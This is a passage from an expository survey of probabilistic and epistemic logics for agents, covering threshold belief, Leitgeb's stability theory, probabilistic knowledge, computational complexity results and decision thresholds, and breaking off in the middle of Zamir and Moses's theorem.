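Because every accessible world has positive weight, this share is 1 only if φ is true at all of them. We therefore need no separate knowledge operator and can treat K_a φ as an abbreviation of P_a(φ) = 1. A "Certainty Theorem" shows that this translation preserves the truth value of every formula of epistemic logic, so certainty obeys S5.

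In one example, urn U contains one black marble and two white ones, and urn V contains one of each. Agent 1 secretly chooses an urn, agent 2 secretly draws a marble from it without knowing which urn it is, and agent 3 sees neither the urn nor the marble. All three agents' probabilities come from the same weights: 1/6 for U and black, 1/3 for U and white, 1/4 for V and black, and 1/4 for V and white. Agent 1's probability for black is 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the urn. Agent 2's is 0 or 1, which means agent 2 knows the colour. Agent 3's is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12.

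In van Eijck's system, an agent must have a prior probability for everything it does not know. An agent that does not know which of two coins somebody tossed has to average their probabilities of heads, whereas Halpern and Tuttle's agent need not assign a probability to which coin it was. To convert an ordinary Kripke structure, van Eijck gives all its worlds the same weight, so a robot that knows nothing about a door will give "open" a probability of 1/2. Knowledge and certainty coincide in the system because it excludes cases where an agent can be certain of something it does not know, such as false certainties and a number drawn uniformly from an interval.

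### Belief as high credence

Credence 1 is too strict a standard for most of what people believe. A popular alternative, often attributed to John Locke, is that people believe a statement if their credence in it exceeds some threshold below 1. Such a threshold isn't enough for knowledge, because a statement with a credence of 0.99 can be false. But it might be enough to define belief, and knowledge could then perhaps be defined as true belief that meets some further condition.

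*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* identifies two serious drawbacks of treating belief as high credence. An agent may believe two statements without believing their conjunction, and its beliefs may contradict one another. A fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner illustrates both. If an agent believes whatever has a credence of at least 0.99, it believes that the first ten tickets will all lose (0.99) and that the eleventh will lose (0.999), but not that all eleven will lose (0.989). It also believes of each ticket that it will lose, while believing that one of them will win, and these beliefs cannot all be true.

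| Statement | Credence | Does the agent believe it? | Does the agent know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 loses | 0.999 | Yes | No |
| Tickets 1 to 10 all lose | 0.990 | Yes | No |
| Tickets 1 to 11 all lose | 0.989 | No | No |
| All 1,000 tickets lose | 0 | No | No |
| One of the tickets wins | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one of them will win. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because for any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery causes it.

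The operator K_i avoids the problem because the agent does not know that any particular ticket will lose. For each ticket, there is an accessible world in which that ticket wins. As with the sender's packets, an agent that knows several facts also knows their conjunction.

Requiring the beliefs to be true does not restore this property. If ticket 1 wins, the agent has 999 true beliefs of the form "this ticket loses", each with a credence of 0.999, but its credence in their conjunction is 0.001.

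One could accept that an agent may believe several statements without believing their conjunction. The agent would then have to keep track of how many beliefs it has used in an argument, because the doubts about each accumulate in the conclusion. It does not have to keep this count when it reasons only from what it knows.

### Stable beliefs

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, keeps the threshold and still allows an agent to believe all the conjunctions of its beliefs. The idea is that belief requires a credence that would stay high as the agent learned more. A proposition A, understood as a set of worlds, is stable if

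P(A | B) > 1/2 for every B that is consistent with A and has positive probability.

The agent's strongest belief must be a stable proposition. The agent believes everything that follows from this proposition, and the threshold for belief is the agent's credence in it.

Suppose a lottery has six tickets whose chances of winning are 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. To test whether a set of tickets is stable, we consider the least favourable evidence, which rules out every ticket in the set except the least likely one. The set is stable if that ticket is still more likely to win than all the tickets outside the set together.

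| The winner is among | Credence | Chance of the least likely ticket in the set | Total chance of tickets outside the set | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Tickets 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Tickets 1 to 3 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Tickets 1 to 4 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Tickets 1 to 5 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Yes |

If the agent's strongest belief is that ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win, its threshold is 0.8. Any statement with a credence of at least 0.8 must be true whichever of the two tickets wins, because a statement that is false in either case has a credence of at most 0.7. The agent therefore believes exactly what is true at both of these worlds. This is the clause for K_i with the two worlds as the accessible ones, so beliefs are closed under conjunction for the same reason that knowledge is. Unlike knowledge, beliefs can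 be false, and the agent's strongest belief would be false if ticket 3 won.

In the fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, "ticket 1 loses" is not stable. If the agent learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, its credence that ticket 1 loses would fall to 1/2. The only stable proposition is that one of the tickets wins, so the threshold is 1 and the agent does not believe that any particular ticket will lose.

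However, what the agent believes depends on how it divides up the possibilities. If it distinguishes only between "ticket 1 wins" and "another ticket wins", then "ticket 1 loses" becomes stable, with a credence of 0.999. Likewise, if the robot distinguishes only between "open" and "shut", then "open" is stable, with a credence of 0.93. But if it also distinguishes 20 equally likely angles at which the door might be open, each angle has a probability of 0.0465, which is less than the 0.07 for "shut", so "open" is no longer stable. The robot could lose its belief that the door is open just by describing the door in more detail.

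Staffel (2016) objects that the theory permits the wrong beliefs in unequal lotteries. Many philosophers think it is irrational to believe that a lottery ticket will lose just because its chances of winning are low. Leitgeb's theory also rules out this belief in a fair lottery where each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, at least if the agent considers each ticket separately. But in the lottery with six tickets, it oddly allows the holder of ticket 3 to believe that this ticket will lose, although the probability of its losing is only 0.89.

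Leitgeb could reply that the context sets the threshold, which should be 1 whenever the evidence is purely statistical. Staffel answers that this extra rule, rather than stability, would then explain which beliefs are rational. The objection is weaker for someone who sees nothing wrong with believing that a ticket will lose, but they would still need an explanation of why the theory treats the two lotteries so differently.

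### Credences that are knowledge

Leitgeb still treats belief as all-or-nothing. Moss (2018) argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* that a credence, such as a credence of 0.4 that it is raining, can be knowledge in the same way as a full belief. This contradicts the idea that whatever an agent knows is certain.

Moss's probabilistic knowledge also differs from what Fagin and Halpern's logic expresses. Their formula K_r(w_r(p) = 0.6) means that the robot knows that its own probability for p is 0.6, a claim that is true or false at each world. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains that for Moss, believing that it is likely to snow is just having a high credence in snow, without a further belief about frequencies, objective chances or anyone's credences. The content of such a belief is the set of probability spaces that give snow a high probability, rather than a set of worlds.

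Moss holds that a credence can be justified without being knowledge. Suppose Elwood attended a rodeo where 60% of the audience got in without a ticket by climbing the fence. The organisers can justifiably have a credence of 0.6 that Elwood climbed the fence. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely than not, yet it seems wrong to hold Elwood liable on this evidence. According to Moss, the organisers do not know that Elwood is 0.6 likely to have climbed the fence, because they cannot rule out that he is an exception to the statistics.

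MacFarlane's main objection is that knowledge has to be true. Suppose you have tossed a fair coin but not yet looked at it. If any credence is knowledge, your credence of 0.5 in heads should be. When you look, you will become certain of heads or of tails, and this will seem to be knowledge too. Either way, you will then know that heads is not 0.5 likely. But if you now know that heads is 0.5 likely, then it is 0.5 likely, and what you will come to believe is false. So you would have to expect looking at the coin to lead you into error.

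One solution is to treat a probabilistic belief as true only relative to someone's information. Each of your two beliefs is then true relative to the information you have at the time. MacFarlane favours this kind of view, but Moss rejects relative truth. Fagin and Halpern's logic avoids the difficulty because its formulas are about the agent's probabilities at a particular world. "My probability for heads is 1/2" can be true before you look and false afterwards, just as "the door is open" can be true at one time and false at another.

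Many philosophers also hold that you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong. This test is hard to apply to a credence. If the coin landed heads, it could easily have landed tails, and in that case it might seem wrong to say that heads was 0.5 likely. Moss replies that the probability of heads in the alternative world depends on how we describe that world. If we describe it as the world where the coin landed tails, the probability is zero, but if we describe it as one where you tossed the coin a bit harder, the probability is 0.5. MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much to the sceptic, since someone who vividly imagines winning the lottery still knows that their ticket has probably lost.

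### Two thresholds in one logic

Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, applies thresholds to another kind of knowledge, knowing what the value of something is. In earlier logics, an agent knows the value of a term, such as a password, if the term has the same value at all accessible worlds. Wang replaces this with a requirement about probability and combines it with the usual threshold for statements:

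- K_i^θ φ is true if agent i gives φ a probability of at least θ, where θ can be any rational number from 0 to 1.
- Kv_i^η(t) is true if there is exactly one value that agent i thinks t has with a probability of at least η, where η must be greater than 1/2.

In Wang's example, an attacker wants to find out which disease somebody has and gives three candidates probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. With η = 0.6, the attacker counts as knowing the disease. If the probabilities are instead 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, the attacker does not know it for any permitted η.

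The second set of numbers also shows why η must exceed 1/2. If we allowed lower thresholds, the attacker would know the value at η = 0.4, where only one candidate qualifies, but not at η = 0.35, where two do. Lowering the threshold could therefore make the attacker lose knowledge. This cannot happen when η stays above 1/2, because two values cannot both have a probability of more than 1/2.

In the lottery with 1,000 tickets, K_i^0.99("this ticket loses") is true for every ticket. But if t is the number of the winning ticket, Kv_i^η(t) is false for every permitted η, because no number has a probability above 0.001. The logic can therefore express that the agent is confident that each ticket will lose but does not know which one will win.

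Wang's logic writes its operator as K_i^θ, but it does not contain knowledge in the sense of S5. The attacker can "know" the wrong disease, and axioms T, 4 and 5 all fail for K_i^θ in general. Wang's logic has two kinds of high confidence, whereas Fagin and Halpern's has confidence and knowledge. Wang proves that every formula consistent with a certain set of axioms is true in some model. But the set includes extra axioms that depend on the formula, and Wang leaves open whether these hold in all models.

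The doubts also add up, as they do for threshold belief. If the agent gives φ ⇒ ψ a probability of at least α and φ a probability of at least β, one of Wang's axioms guarantees only that ψ has a probability of at least α + β − 1. The same happens with knowing values. An attacker who is 70% sure of somebody's disease and 70% sure of their income bracket knows each value at η = 0.7, but the probability that both are right may be as low as 0.4.

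## What each approach costs to compute

More expressive languages usually take more computation to reason in. Dix and colleagues use this as an argument against epistemic logic. Like Kaelbling and colleagues, they suggest that the extra computation may be why planners have not used such logics, and they add that their own framework "has polynomial data complexity". To judge this comparison, we need to know what each side's figures measure.

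Complexity theory asks how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, in the worst case.

| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
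| EXPTIME | A computer can solve them in exponential time, such as 2^n steps |
| NEXP | A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long |

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, while this is widely assumed but not proven for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems. Undecidable problems are outside all these classes, because no algorithm gives the right answer to every input.

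People who ask whether a formalism is efficient may have any of four tasks in mind:

- Satisfiability: given a formula, is there any structure in which it is true? A designer might use this to check that a specification does not contradict itself.
- Model checking: given a structure and a formula, is the formula true in that structure?
- Running a fixed program: how does the computing time grow as the data grow and the program stays the same? This is data complexity.
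- Finding a policy: given a model of the world and a goal, what should the agent do in each situation?

### Satisfiability and small models

There are infinitely many Kripke structures, so we cannot test a formula φ by trying them all. *Completeness and Complexity*, the third chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, proves its completeness theorem using an infinite structure with a world for every maximal consistent set of formulas. But only the subformulas of φ matter, as in the completeness proof for Fagin and Halpern's logic, and φ has at most as many subformulas as symbols.

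Suppose a formula φ has n subformulas. Each is true or false at each world, so there are at most 2^n kinds of world. We can merge worlds of the same kind and adjust the accessibility relations so that φ keeps its truth value. So if φ is satisfiable, it is true in some structure with at most 2^n worlds. There are only finitely many such structures to check, so satisfiability is decidable.

Checking them all would be too slow, but for S5 with one agent we need far fewer worlds. Suppose φ is true at world s of some structure. We first discard every world that is not accessible from s. The remaining worlds are all accessible from one another, so K_i ψ has the same truth value at each of them. For each subformula K_i ψ that is false, we keep one world where ψ is false, and then we delete all the others except s. This leaves at most n + 1 worlds, so a computer can check a proposed structure quickly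 and the problem is in NP. Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that it is NP-complete, like satisfiability for ordinary propositional logic.

With two agents, nested formulas such as K_1 K_2 K_1 ψ can lead to new worlds at every step, and the structure may need exponentially many. But each step uses up one level of nesting, so no chain has to be longer than the formula. An algorithm can follow one chain at a time and reuse its memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. Common knowledge removes this limit because C φ applies at every world that any chain can reach.

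Surprisingly, satisfiability is again NP-complete for a logic with probability but no knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo studied such a logic in 1990, with linear probability formulas but no operator K_i and no nesting. A formula amounts to a system of linear inequalities with one unknown for the probability of each possible world, and 30 basic statements give 2^30 worlds, over a billion. But if a system of 40 such inequalities has any solution, it has one in which at most 40 worlds have positive probability. A proposed solution can therefore be short, which keeps the problem in NP.

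| Logic | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| S5 or KD45, one agent | NP-complete |
| S5 or KD45, two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |
| Linear probability formulas without K_i | NP-complete |
| Knowledge and probability, two or more agents, without consistency | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with consistency, and with uniformity or state-determined probability | PSPACE-complete |
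| The same with consistency but neither of the other two | EXPTIME-complete |

The last three rows are for Fagin and Halpern's combined logic. Consistency only requires an agent to give probability 1 to what it knows, but it can make the logic harder because K_i can then impose a rule on a long chain of worlds. Suppose that 20 basic statements represent the digits of a binary number, and the agent knows this rule: if the number is m, the agent gives probability 1 to its being m + 1, with the count starting again after the largest number. At a world with the number 0, the agent gives probability 1 to worlds with the number 1. Consistency makes these worlds accessible, so the rule holds there too and leads to worlds with the number 2, and so on. A fairly short formula thus forces the structure to contain over a million different worlds.

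Without consistency, the worlds with the number 1 could lie outside the accessible ones, where the rule need not hold. Uniformity would prevent the chain from starting, because the agent would have the same distribution at every world to which it gives positive probability. Requiring agents to be certain of their own credences therefore makes the logic easier to compute with, as well as limiting what they can doubt.

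### Fragments that stay polynomial

Restricting the formulas can further reduce the computation needed. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* treats the probability of an event as the degree to which "the event is probable" is true. Satisfiability in the full language is PSPACE-complete if each action has finitely many possible outcomes and each agent considers finitely many states possible. Deciding satisfiability takes polynomial time for two kinds of rules.

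The gain comes from this logic's version of "A or B", which adds the two degrees of truth and caps the sum at 1. A disjunction of two or more simple statements is therefore fully true if each has degree 1/2, even when some are negated. In two-valued logic, finding truth values that satisfy many disjunctions at once is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

The algorithm starts from the statements that the theory asserts outright and uses them to eliminate alternatives from the disjunctions. If this produces a contradiction, the theory is unsatisfiable. If no more eliminations are possible and there is no contradiction, the theory is satisfiable, because the remaining disjunctions do not conflict with what is asserted. The proof is harder for modal statements, because a formula about an action or an agent's knowledge also constrains other states.

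One of these fragments can express that an action does not increase the probability that an agent knows p, but not that an action does not decrease a given probability. Neither fragment can express exact thresholds such as "at least 0.7".

### Checking a formula in a given structure

Model checking is much easier than satisfiability when the structure is finite and we have a list of its worlds. The computer starts with the shortest subformulas and marks the worlds where each one is true. For K_i ψ, it checks whether ψ is true at all accessible worlds. For w_i(ψ) ≥ b, it adds up the probabilities of the worlds where ψ is true. Common knowledge requires a search through the reachable worlds. The number of steps is on the order of the number of subformulas times the square of the number of worlds, so the task is in P for both knowledge and probability. With 1,000 worlds and 20 subformulas, that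 is on the order of 20 million steps.

A system that runs forever has infinitely many points, so we cannot list them all. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) describes such a system by a finite Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state, and by what each agent observes in each state. The problem is then to decide whether a formula about time and credences is true in the resulting infinite system.

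Suppose an agent remembers all its observations. A simple question is whether its credence in p could ever exceed c, for example whether a robot could ever become more than 99% sure that a door is open. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that no algorithm can answer this question for every Markov chain, even with a single agent.

The proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that read a word letter by letter and move randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. Earlier work showed that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some word leaves it in an accepting state with probability above a given threshold c. The proof turns this into a question about credence by making the letters appear at random, each with the same probability. The agent sees the letters but not the machine's state, and p is true in the accepting states. After the agent sees a word,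 its credence in p is the probability that the machine accepts that word. Every word has a positive chance of appearing, so the agent's credence can exceed c if and only if the machine accepts some word with probability above c.

Model checking is decidable if we leave out probability and keep knowledge, time and perfect memory. For one agent, we only need to track which states are possible now, and a chain with ten states has only 1,024 sets of states. The agent's credences, however, can take infinitely many values, so the undecidability comes from probability, not from the operator K_i. The problem becomes decidable again if we restrict the formula to a fixed number of future steps, because there are then only finitely many sequences of observations to examine.

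### Agents that know only the time

Some questions remain hard even if we instead assume that the agent remembers only the time and its present observation. Even if the agent observes nothing, deciding whether its credence in p will ever be exactly c is as hard as the Skolem problem. That is the problem of deciding whether a sequence in which each number is a fixed linear combination of earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, ever reaches zero. Mathematicians had worked on it since the 1930s, and it was still open when van der Meyden and Patra wrote their paper. The question about credence is easy for c = 0, because the answer depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

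Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko had earlier avoided the hard cases by excluding some thresholds. Their algorithm for a logic of time and probability handles every threshold outside a set that can be made arbitrarily small but not empty. The logic compares only one probability at a time with a threshold.

Applications often also need to compare credences at different times. For example, to say that an adversary learned nothing about a password from watching an exchange, we have to compare its credence before and after. When we compare sums of conditional probabilities and clear the denominators, we get products of probabilities. Van der Meyden and Patra show that if a formula can add and multiply probabilities at different times, model checking is undecidable even for one fixed chain with four states.

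They choose the chain so that one combination of its state probabilities at time n is (1/2)^n and another is n × (1/2)^n. With these two expressions we can encode any polynomial equation in whole numbers. Take x² − 2y² − 1 = 0, where x and y are two times. If we replace x² by the square of x × (1/2)^x, do the same for y, and multiply each term by further powers of 1/2 to balance them, we get

(1/2)^(2x + 2y) × (x² − 2y² − 1) = 0.

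The factor in front is never zero, so this has the same solutions as the original equation, such as x = 3 and y = 2. A general algorithm for such formulas would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no such method exists.

### Running a probabilistic agent program

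Dix and colleagues address a more modest task, in which an agent uses its state and a list of rules to work out which actions to take now. For programs without "not" conditions about actions, they give an algorithm that starts with an empty set of conclusions and applies the rules in rounds.

In each round, the algorithm considers every rule and every way of replacing its variables with objects. It adds the rule's conclusion to the set if the state satisfies the rule's probabilistic conditions, the set already contains whatever conclusions about actions the rule requires, and the preconditions of the actions involved have probability 1. If an action is obligatory, the algorithm also adds that the agent does it and that it is permitted. The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing new or the set contains a contradiction.

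The surveillance agent had to warn about an enemy T80, then also about a T72 with probability 0.5, and was forbidden to move once it sent any warning. The algorithm derives these requirements in three rounds.

| Round | New conclusions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning about the T80 is obligatory, done and permitted |
| 2 | Warning about the T72 is obligatory, done and permitted; moving is forbidden |
| 3 | None |

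The result is the least fixpoint of the rules, which is the smallest set that doesn't grow when the rules are applied to it. The algorithm then checks this set against the preconditions, action constraints and integrity constraints. If the set passes, it is the program's only reasonable status set; otherwise, the program has none.

One rule in this program has three variables: an image, a vehicle in it, and a vehicle that the agent must already warn about. With 100 objects, there are at most 100³, or one million, ways to fill them in. Doubling the number of objects multiplies this by eight. Every round except the last adds at least one conclusion, and the number of possible conclusions is also polynomial in the number of objects, so the total time is polynomial for a fixed program. This assumes that the queries take polynomial time, so the theorem does not cover the time needed to recognise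 a tank in an image.

The argument also requires that conclusions are never withdrawn, but a "not" condition could hold in one round and fail in the next. The paper leaves computing programs with such conditions to future work. Its definition of a reasonable set comes from the stable models of logic programming. Deciding whether a program has a stable model is NP-complete, even when the program is fixed and only the data vary.

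The algorithm is fast partly because it never lists the ordinary states that the agent's uncertain state might stand for. Instead, it combines probability intervals using the developer's conjunction strategy, which can give imprecise answers. For example, if a random variable represents a vehicle that is a T80 with probability 0.3 or a T72 with probability 0.7, the probability that it is both is 0, because no ordinary state contains two objects from the same variable. But the ignorance strategy gives the interval [0, 0.3], and the independence strategy gives 0.21.

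### The linear program behind the weaker semantics

In the semantics that lets an agent act when a precondition has probability p or more, the same algorithm still takes polynomial time if there are no integrity constraints. If there are, the agent has to predict how probable it is that they will hold after it acts. For this, Dix and colleagues use a linear program, which minimises a sum subject to linear constraints. Its unknowns are the probabilities of all the ordinary states before and after the action. It minimises

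the total probability of the new states in which the integrity constraint holds,

subject to the following conditions:

- The probabilities of the old states sum to 1 and match the given probability of each object, as in any compatible structure.
- Every integrity constraint holds before the action with probability at least p.
- The probability of each new state is the sum of the probabilities of the old states that the action turns into it.
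- Each old state's probability lies between bounds calculated from the probabilities of its objects.

In the earlier example, the vehicle was a T80 (0.3) or a T72 (0.7), the location was Loc2 (0.8) or missing, and x was the unknown probability of a T80 at Loc2, between 0.1 and 0.3. An integrity constraint that requires any vehicle on record to have a recorded location initially holds with probability 0.8. After an action that deletes the location if the vehicle is a T72, the constraint would hold only in the state with a T80 at Loc2, so its probability would be x. The linear program finds that the minimum of x is 0.1, which is below p = 0.5, so the agent may not perform the action.

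The bounds on individual states are wrong if we count only actual objects. The lower bound for the state with a T80 and no location is then 0.3, but the paper's example gives this state a probability of 0.1. The lower bound for the empty state is 1, so the program has no solution. Treating "none of the above" as an object with the unassigned probability corrects the bounds, but they then follow from the other conditions, so we can drop them.

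The linear program also differs from the definition it is meant to implement. Under the definition, a state satisfies "if ψ, then χ" whenever the probability of ψ is below p. Suppose ψ has probability 0.5, χ is never true and p is 0.9. This state satisfies the conditional under the definition, but the linear program rejects it because the conditional holds with probability only 0.5. The linear program's result seems more sensible.

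Each random variable contributes one of its objects or none, so the number of ordinary states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Two variables gave 3 × 2 = 6 states, but 20 variables with two objects each give 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. Dix and colleagues observe that a straightforward implementation takes exponential time and space. They do not prove that a better one is impossible, but a simple example shows that the difficulty is real.

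Suppose each region of a map is red, green or blue with probability 1/3 each, and an integrity constraint requires neighbouring regions to have different colours. There is a compatible structure in which this constraint certainly holds if and only if three colours are enough for the map. Given one valid colouring, we can permute its colours in six ways and give each version probability 1/6, so that every region has each colour with probability 1/3. Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-complete, so we should not expect a polynomial-time algorithm for the linear program's conditions.

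However, exponential memory is unnecessary, because the argument of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo applies here too. With 20 variables of two objects each and one integrity constraint, the linear program has 42 conditions once we substitute the definitions of the new states and drop the redundant bounds. If it has a solution, it has an optimal one in which at most 42 of the 3.5 billion states have positive probability, although finding those states is hard.

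### Finding a policy

Updating an agent's belief state takes little computation if we can list the states of the world. With 1,000 states, an update takes about a million multiplications. Deciding what to do is much harder, because the agent has to plan for observations it has not yet made.

An agent that can always see the state can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. Otherwise, the problem is a POMDP, and a policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, the agent may have to choose at 31 points, so there are 2^31 policies, or over two billion. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is at most the number of states.

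Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that the problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps. The reason is the same as in van der Meyden and Patra's theorem. If the agent observes nothing and its actions are the letters of a probabilistic automaton, a plan is a word, and the problem is to decide whether some word succeeds with probability above a threshold.

An approximate answer is often enough. Suppose that each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts 5% less than the previous step's. All rewards after step 180 then add up to less than 0.002, so a planner can ignore them and still come within 0.002 of the best possible total. It still has to solve a 180-step problem, which may be impractical.

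Adding a second agent makes planning harder again, even if both agents have the same goal. In a decentralised POMDP, each agent acts on its own observations and cannot see the other's. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem is NEXP-complete with two agents and a limited number of steps. A single agent can plan from one belief state that summarises its past, but two agents cannot do this separately, because the best action for a robot depends on what the engineer will do after observations that the robot has not seen. A solution must therefore contain both agents' full policies, which are exponentially long.

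Planning is just as hard with knowledge as with probabilities. In epistemic planning, actions change what agents know, and a goal might be for the engineer to know that the robot knows the door is open. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed in 2011 that whether a plan exists is decidable for one agent with S5 knowledge but undecidable for several agents. A series of actions can build up knowledge about knowledge to any depth, which can serve as the unlimited memory of a general-purpose computer.

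### Is the efficiency claim right?

The theorem behind Dix and colleagues' claim is correct, but the claim compares two different kinds of problem. Their polynomial bound applies when the program is fixed and the data grows, while the high complexity figures for epistemic logic are for satisfiability, where the formula is the input. Checking a fixed epistemic formula against a growing structure also takes polynomial time, even with Fagin and Halpern's probability formulas added.

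The contrast also disappears if we count the program as part of the input, which is unfavourable to agent programs. With 1,000 objects, a rule with ten variables has up to 10^30 instances. Even without "not" conditions, agent programs can express whatever the database language Datalog can, and evaluating a Datalog program is EXPTIME-complete by this measure. By comparison, satisfiability in S5 with one agent is only NP-complete.

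Their result is also narrower than the phrase "our framework" suggests. It covers only programs without "not" conditions, and only if either preconditions must be certain or there are no integrity constraints. Computation becomes exponential in the version they find more appealing as an account of uncertainty.

One advantage of probabilistic states is that their simpler semantics works directly on a short description of the situation. Twenty random variables fit on a page, but a Kripke structure for the same situation might need billions of worlds, so even a model-checking algorithm that is polynomial in the number of worlds is of little use. The simpler semantics avoids this by solving an easier problem. It combines intervals by a rule the developer has chosen instead of considering every compatible distribution.

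Dix and colleagues say that they focus on programming agents rather than on how agents construct plans. An agent program takes little computation to run, but that does not show that it would make a better planner than an epistemic logic. Before the surveillance agent starts its first round, a developer has already decided that a probability of 0.5 is enough for a warning and that an agent that sends one must stay where it is.

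## Which approach serves an agent that has to act?

The surveillance agent's developer picked its threshold of 0.5 by hand. If we know what each outcome is worth, we can calculate a threshold instead. Suppose that driving through the doorway gains the robot 10 if the door is open and loses it 50 if the door is shut, and that waiting gains and loses nothing. If the robot's credence that the door is open is c, its expected gain from going is

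10c − 50(1 − c) = 60c − 50.

This is positive when c is above 5/6, or about 0.83. The robot should therefore wait when c is 0.6, because going would lose 14 on average, and go when c is 0.93, because going would gain almost 6 on average.

A robot that goes only if it knows the door is open never goes, because its sensor can always be wrong. It therefore avoids hitting the door but gains nothing. Over 1,000 approaches with one reading each, the robot that follows its credence gets an "open" reading about 580 times. It finds the door open 540 times and hits it 40 times, for a net gain of 5,400 − 2,000 = 3,400.

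The operator K_i is still useful for decisions. In Fagin and Halpern's language, we can write the rule "go if K_r(w_r(p) > 5/6)", and a robot that can read its own credence always knows whether the condition holds. The cautious robot stays put because its rule requires it to know p itself. A designer has to decide which actions should require such knowledge.

### When to insist on knowledge

One reason to insist on knowledge is that an error would do great harm. If hitting the door loses L instead of 50, the threshold becomes L/(L + 10). For a loss of 1,000 it is about 0.99, which the robot reaches after two "open" readings in a row. For a loss of a million it is about 0.99999, which takes six such readings. As long as the loss is finite, the threshold stays below 1 and enough readings will reach it.

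That calculation assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sensor is stuck on "open". The robot's credence then never rises above about 0.99, however many "open" readings it gets in a row, because a stuck sensor would produce the same run. If the loss from a collision is a million, the robot needs information from a different source.

The threshold reaches 1 only if no gain could make up for the error. Some specifications treat an error this way, forbidding an outcome without assigning it a numerical loss.

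Another reason is that nobody may be able to justify a distribution. Suppose we don't know how often the door is open. After one "open" reading, the robot's credence exceeds 5/6 for every prior above 5/14, or about 0.36. So a designer who can defend the claim that the door is open at least 40% of the time can let the robot go. But if every prior is allowed, the expected gain from going is negative under some of them. An extremely cautious robot, which goes only when the expected gain is positive under every distribution over the accessible worlds, will go exactly when the door is open at all of these worlds, which is the condition for K_r p.

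Such caution can lead to a larger loss. If waiting loses 20, perhaps because there is a fire behind the robot, going is better whenever 60c − 50 is above −20, so the threshold falls to 1/2. With a credence of 0.6 and no time to read its sensor, the robot should go, because going loses 14 on average and waiting loses 20. Under the rule "go only if you know that the door is open", the robot would still wait, because the fire does not change what it knows about the door.

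### Conditions that must always hold

If a specification forbids an error, the designer must require knowledge. Moses (2016) proves this in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* as the knowledge of preconditions principle. If a condition φ must hold whenever agent i performs an action α, then agent i must know φ whenever it performs α. The theorem covers actions determined by the agent's local state, meaning that if the agent performs α at one point, it also performs α at every other point where its local state is the same.

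To prove this, suppose that the agent performs α at some point without knowing φ. Then φ is false at some point in the system where the agent has the same local state. Because the local state determines the action, the agent performs α there too, which the specification forbids.

In one of Moses's examples, a bank's cash machines may pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it refuses her. This rule mentions balances and not knowledge, but a machine that paid Alice without the connection would also pay a customer with an empty account.

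The information an agent needs to know a condition depends on the rest of the system. Suppose four computers in a row each hold a number, and the first must print only the largest. It holds 75 and receives "100" from its neighbour. This message is enough if every computer, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received. If the neighbour is only reporting its own number, the first computer has to wait, because one of the others might hold 150. If there might be a fifth computer, even all four numbers are not enough. The first computer can also learn from silence. If all the computers start together, each message takes one tick of the clock, and computers forward only numbers larger than any they have already sent, the first computer knows after three ticks that no larger number is on its way.

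The principle constrains any program that meets the specification, whether or not the programmer has heard of epistemic logic.

By this principle, if the specification says that the robot must never drive into a shut door, a robot with only this sensor can comply only by never driving through the doorway. The designer has to add a better source of information or accept a weaker specification. Similarly, Moses observes that if only guilty people may ever go to jail, the judge must know that the defendant is guilty. Criminal courts instead require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a weaker standard under which some verdicts are wrong.

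### Conditions that must usually hold

Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, study specifications of this weaker kind, such as "when the robot drives through, the door is open with probability at least 0.95". Their main theorem is an equation:

expected credence in φ when the agent performs α = probability that φ holds when the agent performs α.

The theorem assumes that the system has finitely many runs with given probabilities, that agents can tell the time, and that the agent performs α at most once per run. The agent's credence comes from conditioning on its local state. To prove the theorem, we group the runs in which the agent performs α by its local state at that moment. Within each group, the probability that φ holds is the agent's credence in φ, so the overall probability that φ holds when the agent performs α is the average of these credences.

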